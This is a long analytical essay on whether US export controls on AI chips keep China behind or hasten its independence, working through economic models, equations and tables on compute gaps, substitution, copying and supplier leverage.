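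Amodei's larger point was that developers spend these savings on smarter models, because a smarter model is worth so much more. He expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both it and the United States would have such systems. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, that temporary lead might become a lasting one. The follower here keeps trying and falls further behind, whereas in preemption a small lead makes the follower quit.

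A country's lead in chips can be much larger than that of its biggest developer, however. The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent, a fivefold difference. In its scenario, China puts most of its chips into a single project with 10 percent of the world total, while the largest American developer has 15 to 20 percent. That developer has only 1.5 to 2 times as many chips as the Chinese project, and China trails by three to six months in the scenario through 2028. Even on a view favourable to denial, then, a follower can offset much of its shortage by concentrating its chips.

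The AI Futures Project thinks China could not make up the rest with talent, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. It models a thousandfold increase in the research workforce, with every new member as good as the best human, and finds that progress speeds up only 25-fold. It concludes that a Chinese advantage of two- to fourfold in talent "barely even registers". That conclusion is hasty, because if research speed followed a simple power law, the same figures would imply that a fourfold increase in the workforce nearly doubles the pace. The true effect could be smaller, since the modeled researchers are also better than today's, or larger, since a shortage of compute should slow progress most when the workforce is enormous.

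There is better evidence that compute limits the search for new methods. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) points out that companies with more advanced chips can run far more experiments, and that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named the embargo on high-end chips as his company's main constraint. His complaint suggests that the controls slow DeepSeek down, but it doesn't show by how much.

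Whether more experiments widen the lead depends on how well the leader keeps its discoveries secret. Suppose the leader has four times the follower's compute, and its efficiency doubles every eight months while the follower's doubles every twelve. After two years, the leader's efficiency has risen eightfold and the follower's fourfold, so the gap in effective compute has grown from fourfold to eightfold.

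Supporters of denial disagree more than they seem to notice about whether a compute advantage produces an algorithmic one. Anthropic expects it to, especially as AI models take over more of the research, and expects the advantage to compound. The AI Futures Project calls algorithmic secrets "leaky" because developers learn from each other's papers, products and former employees. It argues that China therefore cannot open up a large algorithmic lead, but the same leaks would also stop the United States from opening one.

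Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has tightened chip controls and curbed distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and American models have a growing lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, Washington has left the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China compensates by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad.

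A 24-month lead, the upper end of Anthropic's range, would require more than chips. If effective compute keeps growing almost twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example of rising budgets, a 12-month lead requires about twelve times the follower's effective compute. A study Anthropic cites finds that stricter controls could give the United States close to that, an elevenfold advantage in compute. A 24-month lead requires an advantage of about 135-fold in effective compute. To get that far ahead, the leader would also need much better methods that the follower could not copy, unless growth slowed enough for the same advantage to produce a longer lead.

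In May 2026 Anthropic put American models at least several months ahead and attributed the narrow gap to smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation. That explanation may well be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because even a narrow gap can be blamed on leaks rather than counted against the theory. A fairer test would be whether the gap widens after enforcement improves. The gap had not clearly widened since January 2025, when Amodei made his estimate of seven to ten months, although the two figures are not strictly comparable. Anthropic's explanation also implies that denying chips is not enough by itself, since a follower with modest compute can still copy a model it can query.

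Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells models in competition with Chinese developers, and in its paper it asks the government to restrict those developers' chips, act against the copying of American models and promote American AI abroad. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, complains in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (ChinAI) that many people qualified to criticise the paper now work for the company or hope to. The commercial interest is a reason for more caution about figures that depend on the company's judgement, such as the 12 to 24 months, but it does not refute the argument. Pilz and colleagues, who worked at a university and research institutes, had already published the core of the argument in 2023.

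Timing matters to all these writers. The AI Futures Project thinks China may make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States strictly controls equipment and components. It concedes that China will be in a strong position if the decisive advances come only in the 2030s. Ding notes that Amodei's window of 2026–2027 had become 2028 in Anthropic's later paper. He argues that over a decade or more, the drawbacks of denial, such as a Chinese chip industry beyond the reach of future controls, would matter more and the benefits less.

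### When a state gains by holding a rival back

A leader could preserve its lead and still lose by the policy, if denial costs it more than the lead is worth. Bai, Jin and Lu (2025), in *Technological rivalry and optimal dynamic policy in an open economy*, ask when a government gains by influencing research in another country. In their model, people either make goods or look for better ways of making them. A country's stock of ideas *T* changes according to

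*T*ₜ = (1 − *δ*)*T*ₜ₋₁ + *αR*ₜ

where *R* is the number of researchers, *α* is their productivity and *δ* is the share of ideas that go out of date. People move into research until its expected reward equals a production worker's wage. The home government can therefore discourage foreign research by lowering the profit from new ideas or by raising the cost of finding them.

The home country gains if foreigners do less research on the goods it exports and more on the goods it imports. Foreign progress in its export industries creates competition, while progress elsewhere makes its imports cheaper. With two countries and settled technologies, the best tariffs on any two foreign goods *j* and *k* satisfy

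*t*ⱼ − *t*ₖ = (1/*θ*) × (*X*ⱼ/*Y*ⱼ − *X*ₖ/*Y*ₖ)

Here *X* is the home country's net exports of a good, *Y* is foreign output of it, and *θ* is higher when ideas vary less in quality. Suppose *θ* is 2, the home country's net exports of chips equal 40 percent of foreign chip output, and its net imports of clothing equal 20 percent of foreign clothing output. The tariff on foreign chips should then be 30 percentage points higher than the tariff on foreign clothing. If technology never changed, the two tariffs should be equal, so the whole difference is meant to steer foreign research.

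This gives denial some support, since the home country gains even without a military motive. The support is indirect because the government in the model uses tariffs, export taxes and research subsidies, and the country exports consumer goods that foreign researchers don't need for their work. An export tax affects foreign research only by raising foreign prices. Bai and colleagues show that higher prices have two opposite effects on research. They raise the foreign interest rate, which makes the future profits from an idea worth less today, but they also lower real wages, which makes research cheaper. Which effect is larger depends on how readily consumers shift their spending between years. The model includes nothing like a chip embargo, which raises the cost of AI research directly.

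The foreign government is also passive in the main version. When Bai and colleagues let it retaliate, the home country sets more moderate tariffs and both countries lose. The foreign country still loses less than when it cannot respond.

Their results on commitment are more useful for a government that often changes policy. A government that can bind itself to future trade policy needs research subsidies only to correct ordinary market failures, but one that cannot should subsidise domestic research while its technology is still developing, because better technology at home discourages research abroad. Washington's shifting controls and subsidies for chip factories look more like the second case.

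The basic model leaves out diffusion. A companion model in *Optimal Trade Policy with International Technology Diffusion* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adds knowledge that spreads through trade. In that model, a country should lower its export tax on a partner if its exports help the partner learn and the partner's higher productivity benefits the exporting country in return. Supporters of denial would say that China's progress in AI does not benefit the exporting country.

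*The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* (2024), an article in the *Journal of Chinese Political Science*, models chip policy more closely by using a Stackelberg game, in which the United States moves first and can set its controls at any level of strictness. The article concludes that Washington can use its advantage in semiconductors to force difficult trade-offs on China. That claim is weaker than it may appear, because a follower can accept heavy losses and still catch up. Some of the American advantage also comes from the structure of the game. A first mover can always choose what it would have chosen in a simultaneous game, so if the follower has a single best reply to each move, going first never leaves the leader worse off.

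A sliding scale does allow a question that a yes-or-no choice rules out, which is how strict the controls should be. Take a simple example of such a game. Let *s* be the strictness of the controls, from 0 to 1, and let *e* be the part of the loss that the follower makes good with substitutes. The follower chooses *e* to minimise

(*s* − *e*)²/2 + *ce*²/2

where *c* measures how costly substitution is, and its best choice is *e* = *s*/(1 + *c*). The leader gains *s* − *e* but loses *s*²/2 in sales. If *c* is 1 and the leader ignores the follower's response, it sets *s* at 1, the follower recovers half the loss, and the leader's payoff is zero. A leader that anticipates the response sets *s* at 0.5 and gets 0.125. If *c* is 4, the best strictness rises to 0.8. The leader should therefore be strictest where the follower would find substitution hardest. An obvious candidate is the extreme ultraviolet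 lithography machine for making advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML has managed to build.

### If a fixed capability is enough

The performance effect may keep the leader ahead without making it safe. A follower that trains a model good enough to help design a pathogen has the capability it wanted, even if the leader trained one a year earlier and now has a better model. The access effect means that the follower will probably be able to train such a model eventually.

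Lennart Heim, who helped develop the access-and-performance model, accepts much of this. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025), he predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that the number of copies each country could run mattered more. Even American companies had used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with much less could still train a competitive one. A chip shortage does more to limit how many copies it can run. With ten times China's compute, Heim argues, the United States could field ten times as many AI workers in fields from drug discovery to logistics, and the gains would accumulate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* likewise treats the goal as a self-sustaining AI industry rather than any single model.

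Heim's ratio may be too high. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that the United States would have three times as many AI chips as China at the end of 2025, and a larger lead in computing power. Even a tenfold lead would be less decisive in war than in the economy, because a government can move compute to its priorities. If China had a tenth of the American total and gave half of it to its armed forces, it could run as many copies of an AI model for military use as the United States could with 5 percent of its own compute. Amodei himself expects China to direct more of its talent and capital to military uses if the two countries' models are equally good.

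Chips also bring no benefit until organisations learn to use them. Ding found that electricity took decades to change armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI follows that pattern, much of a tenfold advantage in compute could bring little benefit for years. But AI may spread faster than electricity did, particularly if it helps to build and install its successors. Slow adoption would hold back China too. Ding reports that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, which counts against Anthropic's fear that China would adopt AI faster.

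The other reply to the objection is that a lead helps with defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a leader could use its better models to find software weaknesses before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. Even if models reached a performance ceiling, the leader could run more or faster copies than an attacker. Anthropic offers an example from April 2026, when it gave selected partners early access to its model Mythos Preview. Using it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Even a few months' lead is useful here if defenders get the model and install the repairs before attackers have a similar one.

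The defensive argument is much weaker in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Running more copies would not necessarily help, and a treatment would still have to be tested and manufactured. Denial helps against such threats mainly by delaying when the follower can pose them.

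## The case that denial undermines itself

Critics of denial accept that losing an input hurts the follower at first, but they argue that denial also changes who supplies the follower's market. While a Chinese company can buy Nvidia's chips, it has little reason to accept a weaker domestic chip with unfinished software, so the domestic maker earns little and improves slowly. Once the United States bans the sale, the domestic maker gains those customers, and their money and feedback help it improve. The leader's chip companies lose revenue that would have paid for their next designs. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, concluded in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* that the United States was speeding up China's rise.

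Part of this argument appeared in the Cournot example, where a full substitute became valuable to the follower only after denial. That example took the leader's control of the input as given, but other models explain where that control comes from and how using it can weaken it.

### Power and insulation

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, study a hegemon, a country that controls an input others want and can threaten to cut it off. Their main example is American control of financial services. A target that gives in to the hegemon's demands keeps the input and earns *V*, less the cost of the concession, *T*. A target that refuses loses the input and earns a smaller amount, *V*°. It gives in only if

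*V* − *T* ≥ *V*°

The hegemon can therefore demand at most *V* − *V*°, and this gap is its power. Its power grows when its input becomes more useful, which raises *V*, and when the alternatives get worse, which lowers *V*°.

The target's government sets its policies before the hegemon makes its threat, knowing that the hegemon will demand everything the country gains from using the foreign input. Suppose a country earns 100 with the input and 60 without it, because its own industry stayed small while everyone bought from the hegemon. The hegemon demands 40 and leaves the country with 60. If the country had kept the input out from the start, its own industry would have had more users and improved, and the country might have earned 70. It therefore does better to cut itself off in advance, which leaves the hegemon with nothing. In the basic version of the model, every country bans the hegemon's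 service and subsidises its own, and all of them end up poorer than if nobody had been able to threaten them.

Each departure also leaves the remaining countries with less to lose by leaving, because a payment system is less useful when fewer countries use it. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". Something similar may apply to chips, because a factory's cost per chip falls with volume and programmers write software for the chips most people use. In an earlier version of the paper, Clayton and colleagues (2024) give the example of Russia, which built its own bank-messaging system after the sanctions of 2014. That system may have reduced the harm when some Russian banks later lost access to SWIFT, the main international network.

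The theory is about coercion, however, and a leader that denies an input has already carried out its threat. The follower already receives only *V*° and has a strong incentive to raise it, but denial may still slow its efforts. Clayton and colleagues assume that a country that loses access to the old financial system cannot build a new one in the medium run. On that assumption, denial works best against a follower that has not prepared.

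Countries that the leader still supplies may also start to protect themselves against future restrictions. ITIF counted 120 countries, including Israel, India and Singapore, that would have faced caps on advanced chips under the AI Diffusion Rule. Washington withdrew the rule, but those governments had already learned that the United States might limit their supply.

### Why a small rival supplier matters

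If the hegemon withholds its products, the price of the target's whole basket of foreign supplies rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *ω*))^(1/(*σ* − 1))

where *ω* is the hegemon's share of that basket and *σ* measures how easily buyers can replace one country's product with another's. Clayton and colleagues set *σ* at 1.78 for finance and 6 for all other goods and services. The table gives the resulting price multiples.

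| Share the hegemon controls | Finance | Other goods and services |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 19 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 366 | 2.5 |

A supplier's power grows more than proportionally with the share it controls. In finance, a supplier whose share drops from 90 to 80 percent can cause only about an 8-fold price increase by withholding supply, down from 19-fold. The supplier that picks up the missing 10 percent gains little power, because withholding that share would raise the price by only 14 percent. A country can thus gain a lot of security by diversifying a few critical inputs and leaving the rest of its trade unchanged.

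American companies' 96 percent share of AI computing capacity puts them near the steep end of this curve. If Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, won even a modest share of sales in third countries, Washington might lose much of its leverage there. But the formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell as much as buyers want without raising their prices. A Chinese chipmaker short of factory capacity cannot do that, and controls on chipmaking equipment help keep its capacity small.

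The hegemon can also protect its position by promising to take less. If it commits to demanding only 20 in the earlier example, the country keeps 80, which is more than the 70 it would earn on its own. The country therefore stays, and the hegemon gets 20 rather than nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove that a modest enough commitment leaves both the hegemon and the other countries better off than no commitment. They see international organisations as one way to make the promise believable.

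Washington has found such promises hard to make. In April 2025 it banned sales of some AI chips designed for China, and in July it reversed the ban. According to the World Economic Forum (2025), major American firms agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from Chinese sales. Chinese regulators then summoned companies such as Tencent and ByteDance and urged them to justify buying Nvidia's H20 and to favour domestic chips (*Is It Too Late for the US to Change Its Chip Strategy*, The Diplomat, 2025). This is the theory's insulation policy, applied to a chip that was back on sale. Officials gave the risk of another ban as one reason and a fear of tracking systems in American chips as another.

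The theory has only one hegemon, so it leaves out China's leverage. Beijing responded to the controls by requiring licences for exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes the result as a two-way contest.

### A sanction that brings in new suppliers

Park (2021), in *A Model of the Chip War*, explains how an export ban can create the competitors that the banned seller had kept out of the market. The model draws on a 2019 dispute in which Japan restricted exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea and Korean firms turned to new suppliers.

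One advanced supplier sells to two customers. Two potential rivals have worse technology and could enter the market only after investing to improve it. A customer that switched to a rival would also have to spend money adapting its factory to lower-quality inputs. Before the sanction, the rivals stay out because the established supplier can match any offer they make with a better product. A customer can win a lower price by threatening to switch, but the threat is believable only if the customer is willing to pay for a rival's whole investment.

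The sanction stops the established supplier from undercutting competitors. While it lasts, a newcomer can charge enough to recover some of its investment, so the customer needs to contribute less. When the sanction ends, the newcomer has already paid for its improvements and stays in the market. The established supplier loses all its profit from the sanctioned customer and some of its profit from the other customer, which can bargain harder now that there is a second supplier.

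A longer sanction can backfire more. Suppose a newcomer must invest 30 and can earn 10 a year while its competitor is absent. It will not enter during a two-year sanction, when it would earn only 20, but it will during a four-year sanction, when it would earn 40. Park adds that the customer may or may not gain from the extra years, since it also has to wait longer for full competition.

The result depends on two conditions. First, the newcomers must be close enough to the frontier for the customer to profit from working with them. If none is, the customer stops producing until the sanction ends. Second, the suppliers must compete. If the established firm shares its profits with potential entrants, or its government persuades other governments to join the sanction, the customer loses all its profit while the sanction lasts.

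Washington has sought the cooperation it needs by bringing Japan and the Netherlands into its equipment controls. Cooperation is harder to arrange for AI chips because some of the most likely entrants are Chinese, and no payment from Washington would keep Huawei out of its home market. The lack of a viable entrant protects the sanction on the most advanced lithography machines. Park's argument is therefore a stronger objection to controls on chips than to controls on the machines that make them.

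Park also assumes that the established supplier produces at no cost and has unlimited capacity. A real chip maker with limited capacity can sell to other buyers instead, so it loses less from a ban. Economies of scale normally keep newcomers out, but a sanction can give a newcomer the orders it needs to reach an efficient size.

### Export controls and forced technology transfer

A follower can also respond by bargaining with access to its market. *Who Starts the Trade War* (Wang and Zhou, 2020) models a North that makes a strategic good, such as semiconductors, and a South that cannot. Manufacturers produce more cheaply with the good, but Northern firms also know a less productive method that does not need it.

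The North decides whether to ban exports of the strategic good. At the same time, the South decides whether to restrict imports of manufactured goods and admit Northern firms only if they produce locally and share their technology. The table applies Wang and Zhou's formulas to one set of illustrative values (*σ* = 2, *T* = 2.4, *τ* = 3 and *γ* = 4 in their notation). Each cell shows the quantity of manufactured goods a worker's wage buys, first in the North and then in the South, with free trade set at 100.

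| | South trades freely | South restricts imports and demands technology |
|---|---|---|
| **North sells** | 100, 100 | 92, 103 |
| **North bans exports** | 150, 50 | 93, 81 |

If the South does nothing, a ban greatly benefits the North, because all manufacturing moves there. But the South then does better by demanding technology (81 against 50). Northern firms accept, since they gain more from the Southern market than they lose to new competitors. Whatever the other side does, the North does better by banning exports and the South does better by demanding technology. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to intervene, which leaves both worse off than under free trade. The South is left with the less productive method, and Northern firms have to produce abroad, which costs them more than exporting.

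The two sides could sustain an agreement if they played the game repeatedly and each threatened to punish a breach forever. In this example, the North would gain 50 at once by breaking the agreement and lose about 7 in every later year, so it would comply only if it valued next year's payoff at 88 percent or more of this year's.

Wang and Zhou describe China's demands for technology as its best response to foreign export controls. In their model, however, the South gains by restricting imports even when the North sells freely (103 against 100 in the table). This holds whenever producing abroad costs more than shipping goods, as they assume it does. Lifting the export ban would therefore not by itself end the South's policy.

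The payoffs also measure only what people can buy, which in the bad outcome falls by 7 percent in the North and 19 percent in the South. A Northern government that cares mainly about its lead might prefer that result to free trade. A demand for technology also works only on firms that want to operate in the South, so a company that has given up on the Chinese market has no reason to comply.

### A simulation that assumes its conclusion

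Some researchers simulate the rivalry rather than solve for an equilibrium. Woods (2023), in *When the chips are down*, used a form of Q-learning, in which simulated players discover good moves by trial and error. A simulation from 2025 combines Q-learning with three equations:

d*X*/d*t* = *a*(*Z*) − *b*(*Y*)

d*Y*/d*t* = *c*(*X*) − *dY*²

d*Z*/d*t* = *e*(*X*, *Y*)

Here *X* is the strictness of American controls, *Y* is Chinese investment in technology, and *Z* is how far the world has split into separate technological systems. In the simulation, Chinese investment rises quickly and then levels off, while the world gradually splits into two such systems.

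Both results follow from the modeller's choice of equations. The term *c*(*X*) makes Chinese investment rise when controls tighten, and the term *dY*² makes further increases ever more costly. If the controls stay constant, investment settles at √(*c*/*d*), so a fourfold increase in *c* doubles it. The modeller also assumes that the function *e* pushes the world towards a split. If *c* instead fell as *X* rose, because denial discouraged the follower as it does in the patent races, the same equations would show investment shrinking. No variable represents what the investment achieves, so the simulation cannot show whether China catches up.

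The Q-learning part updates a score *Q* for each action *a* in each situation *s*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

After each move, the player shifts the score a fraction *α* of the way towards the reward *r* plus the discounted value of the best next move. If an action always gives a reward of 10, future rewards are ignored and *α* is 0.5, the score goes from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. The player learns which actions are rewarding, but the modeller has already set the value of technological leadership and the penalty for economic damage. Woods argues that this approach avoids the strong assumptions about rationality that make signalling models hard to test. That is an advantage, but with simulated data the approach can only illustrate how the rivalry might go.

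### The sales that pay for research

The critics' other main argument is that denial slows the leader's own research. A chip company pays for its next design out of sales of the current one, so a smaller market means less research. Long (2025) estimates in the ITIF report *Decoupling Risks* that American firms would lose about $77 billion in semiconductor sales in the first year after a complete break with China. That hypothetical break covers all semiconductors, so it goes far beyond the controls on AI chips.

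Long also estimates that South Korean firms would gain about $21 billion of those sales, European Union firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion and mainland Chinese firms $9 billion. If firms everywhere spent a fifth of their sales on research, denial would cut American research spending by about $15 billion and raise mainland Chinese research spending by less than $2 billion.

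About four-fifths of the sales that American firms lose go to companies in allied economies, which creates a dilemma for the United States. If the allies keep selling, China still gets many of its chips and American firms lose the business for little purpose. If the allies join the ban, China loses more chips, but its own producers gain a larger market.

Lost sales do not always reduce research. A company that can sell every chip it makes elsewhere loses little by giving up Chinese customers. Washington could also replace the lost money with subsidies, at a cost of about $15 billion a year in this example. The International Center for Law & Economics notes in *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* that the controls may help American firms by holding back Chinese competitors. But a sudden ban can cause losses that a company has no time to avoid. ITIF reports that the restrictions on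 the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, cost the company $5.5 billion.

### Evidence that critics cite from China

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, November 2024), published before DeepSeek became widely known, argued that controls based on hardware thresholds were futile. Its main case was Hunyuan-Large, a model that Tencent had trained on H20 chips, which were then legal to export. Tencent got more from these chips through several methods, including using less precise arithmetic and splitting the model across many chips. The paper also found that Tencent had used restricted A100 and H100 chips for other models.

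The case shows that Chinese developers could build a strong model within the rules of the time, but it is weaker evidence that denial strengthened them. Tencent's training software came from Microsoft, and American university laboratories short of chips used similar methods. Tencent also still relied on Nvidia, so a supporter of denial could cite the case as a reason to ban the H20.

ITIF focuses on substitution. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 chip in 2019. After American restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China, where it was making a slightly better version by 2022. In 2025 analysts expected the next versions to match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost. That would be real progress, though the H100 was by then three years old.

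Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, argue that restrictions raise the value of a different kind of substitute, open models, because developers can run and adapt them without depending on a foreign supplier. Around four American policy events, weekly copying of software repositories related to language models rose by 0.143 copies per repository (about one extra copy every seven weeks) among developers the researchers linked to China, and by 0.012 among those they linked to the United States.

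This evidence is suggestive at best. Jin and colleagues inferred a developer's country from the hour of the day, and one of the four events was the signing of the CHIPS Act, which is mainly a subsidy law. Both governments had also promoted open-source AI before the chip controls began. The mechanism still fits the theory of fragmentation, because each developer who improves an open model makes it more attractive to the next. Over time, an open Chinese system could attract users whom Washington never tried to restrict.

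### Motive and ability

Supporters of denial reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025) quotes China's 2015 plan, *Made in China 2025*, which called for breakthroughs in core chips. ITIF's own figures support the point, showing that China's government created semiconductor investment funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second fund was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second. The controls of 2022 may have added to an effort that was already under way.

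Controls may have changed the motives of Chinese companies more than those of the government. Beijing already wanted domestic chips, while companies such as Tencent wanted the best chips they could buy. Denial gave these companies more reason to buy domestic chips, which brought Chinese chip makers customers that subsidies alone had not won them.

Even a much stronger motive may achieve little if the follower lacks the means. Suppose a follower puts effort *e* into a substitute, each unit of effort produces *k* units of progress, and each unit of progress is worth *v*. If the effort costs *ce*²/2, the follower's best choice is *e* = *vk*/*c*, and its progress is

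*ke* = *k*²*v* / *c*

Ability is squared in this formula because a less able follower gets less from each unit of effort and so also makes less effort. If denial doubles the value of a substitute but halves the follower's ability to develop one, progress falls by half. Denial speeds up substitution only if *v* rises by a larger factor than *k*² falls.

Controls on chips mainly raise *v*, while controls on equipment mainly lower *k*. Selling the equipment while banning the chips would therefore be the combination most likely to backfire. ITIF accepts much of this reasoning. It argues that "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish," so it opposes broad chip bans but supports allied controls on advanced chipmaking equipment.

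Ability can also change with practice. Gupta and colleagues thought China's biggest hurdle would be writing software that made full use of its own chips. Engineers improve such software by using the chips and fixing problems, and a protected market gives them more chances to do so. A ban on foreign chips could therefore raise *k* in software even while a ban on equipment holds it down in manufacturing.

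## The case that denial only buys time, and when a restricted rival catches up

Denial can slow a follower for several years and still leave it more independent in the end, so supporters and critics of the policy may both be right about different periods. Some analysts conclude that the policy's value depends on when a lead in AI would bring the greatest military or economic advantage.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) published a brief on this question in early 2025. If AI transforms economies and armies within two or three years, China will have too few advanced chips to run the new systems widely when it matters most. If the change takes ten years or more, China will probably make its own advanced chips by then, and the controls will have hastened its independence while costing American companies revenue. ICLE doesn't choose between these forecasts and gives less attention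 to the years in between, although the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom it quotes, expected the change around 2030 or soon after.

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, stated the same bet explicitly in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters* (2025). "China will win because of these restrictions long-term," he said, unless AI has large effects first. He expected that it would, so he thought the argument supported the controls. Lambert, the other guest, said that if the controls were mistimed, China might end up with more chipmaking capacity than the rest of the world and sell subsidised chips abroad, after Nvidia and TSMC had lost their Chinese sales.

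The technology analyst Ben Thompson was more critical. In January 2025 he wrote in his newsletter, Stratechery, that a chip ban might help in the short term, since DeepSeek would do better with more compute. But he expected the ban to create competitors in the long run in chips and chipmaking equipment, which the United States dominated. ICLE reports that a month later he proposed selling China finished chips while tightening controls on equipment.

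People who accept this reasoning can still recommend opposite policies. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) defended the decision to license Nvidia's H200 chips, arguing that AI progress had plateaued. Progress during the rest of 2026 contradicted that premise, and by the same reasoning, faster progress strengthens the case for tight controls. The commentary was a response to former officials, including Jake Sullivan, who also began by asking whether superintelligence was near.

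It also matters whether the leader wanted more than a delay. In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, Goswami (2026) separates denial meant to last from denial meant to hold a country back temporarily, perhaps to make it negotiate, and argues that each should be judged by its own aim. Goswami finds that some targets, such as India, gained lasting strength by building their own capabilities in response to restrictions. A leader that needed only a ten-year delay could count even that outcome as a success.

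### When better methods can close a compute gap

Suppose the compute gap stays the same and the follower tries to catch up by using better methods. The leader can copy those methods. A small illustrative model shows how slowly the leader would have to copy them for the follower to catch up.

Let *k* be the natural logarithm of the compute gap, so that a tenfold gap gives *k* = 2.3. Both sides improve their methods at some common pace. The follower, pressed by scarcity, finds extra improvements at a rate *r* a year, and the leader copies them at a rate *d*, so that a typical improvement reaches it after 1/*d* years. If *x* is the logarithm of the follower's lead in efficiency, then

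yearly change in *x* = *r* − *d* × *x*

The lead grows at first, but as it grows the leader has more to copy. It levels off at *r*/*d*, where copying cancels the extra improvements. The follower matches the leader's effective compute only if *r*/*d* exceeds *k*, and the number of years it needs is then

*t* = −(1/*d*) × ln(1 − *dk*/*r*)

The table sets *r* at 0.7, which would double the follower's relative efficiency every year if the leader copied nothing.

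| Time the leader takes to copy | Limit of the follower's efficiency lead | Years to close a fourfold gap | Years to close a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.4-fold | Never | Never |
| One year | 2.0-fold | Never | Never |
| Two years | 4.1-fold | 9.3 | Never |
| Four years | 16-fold | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| Never copies | None | 2.0 | 3.3 |

If *r* stays fixed, the follower catches up only if the leader takes longer to copy the follower's methods than the follower would need to close the gap unopposed. Closing a tenfold gap would take 3.3 years. It is hard to imagine the leader taking that long to copy methods that the follower publishes, as DeepSeek does. A follower that kept its methods secret would have a better chance.

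The leader might also not copy some of the follower's methods because it has no use for them. Thompson describes how DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 chip to manage traffic between chips, which made sense only because American rules had limited the H800's connections. American developers with better chips had little reason to do the same. But such a method makes up for a handicap in the follower's chips, so it reduces *k* without giving the follower an efficiency lead over a developer that doesn't have the handicap.

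The value of 0.7 for *r* is generous to the follower. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency rises almost threefold a year, so the follower in the table would have to improve almost sixfold a year before any copying. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past techniques and suggests that rival states already have enough hardware to discover methods like the current ones, and that export controls are therefore unlikely to slow their algorithmic progress. But if the follower only matches the leader's progress, *r* is zero, so it has no efficiency lead and the whole compute gap remains.

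### When the follower copies the leader

Methods also flow from the leader to the follower, and the closest published relative of this model deals with that direction. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures capability on an index. The leader advances at a pace *ν* and the follower's own research at a pace *a*, while copying closes a share *δ* of the gap each month. The gap moves towards

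*G*\* = (*ν* − *a*) / *δ*

Suppose the leader gains 10 points a month, the follower's own research adds 4, and copying closes half the gap each month. The gap settles at 12 points. If denial halves the follower's own research, the gap grows to 16 points and settles there. Copying therefore keeps even a weak follower within a fixed distance of the leader, but it can't put the follower ahead, because nothing is left to copy once the two are level. The follower can overtake only if its own research is faster than the leader's progress.

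Copying also slows down before the two draw level. If the leader stops altogether, the follower needs

*T*\* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*₀/*a*)

months to close a starting gap of *G*₀. In Gan's main example a follower six months behind takes 12 months to reach a leader that has stopped, because most of its early progress comes from copying and less remains to copy every month. Copying supplies 81 percent of its progress at the start. Gan infers that share from the two durations, which come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so it isn't a measurement of how much China copies.

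Gan then compares ways of widening the lead. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, a stand-in for hardware restrictions, raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the growth of its research capacity raises it to 13.3, and halving the rate of copying raises it to 14.9. The cut to copying has the largest effect, but it is also the largest of the three cuts, so this comparison doesn't establish that a government should protect its laboratories' secrets before it restricts chips. In the simpler version of the model, with constant speeds, halving either the follower's own research or its copying raises the catch-up time to a little over 16 months. Gan leaves out what each policy would cost, so the choice depends on which is easier to achieve.

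### From a compute gap to a delay

A gap in compute turns into a delay once we know how fast the frontier is moving. If the leader's effective compute grows at a yearly rate *g* in logarithms, and the follower grows equally fast from a lower level, the follower's lag in years is

lag = *k* / *g*

If the frontier grows tenfold a year, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power is one year behind. With the same gap, the lag is 20 months if the frontier grows fourfold a year and 40 months if it grows twofold. The number of months China trails therefore depends on the speed of the frontier as well as the shortage of chips, which matters when using that number to judge denial.

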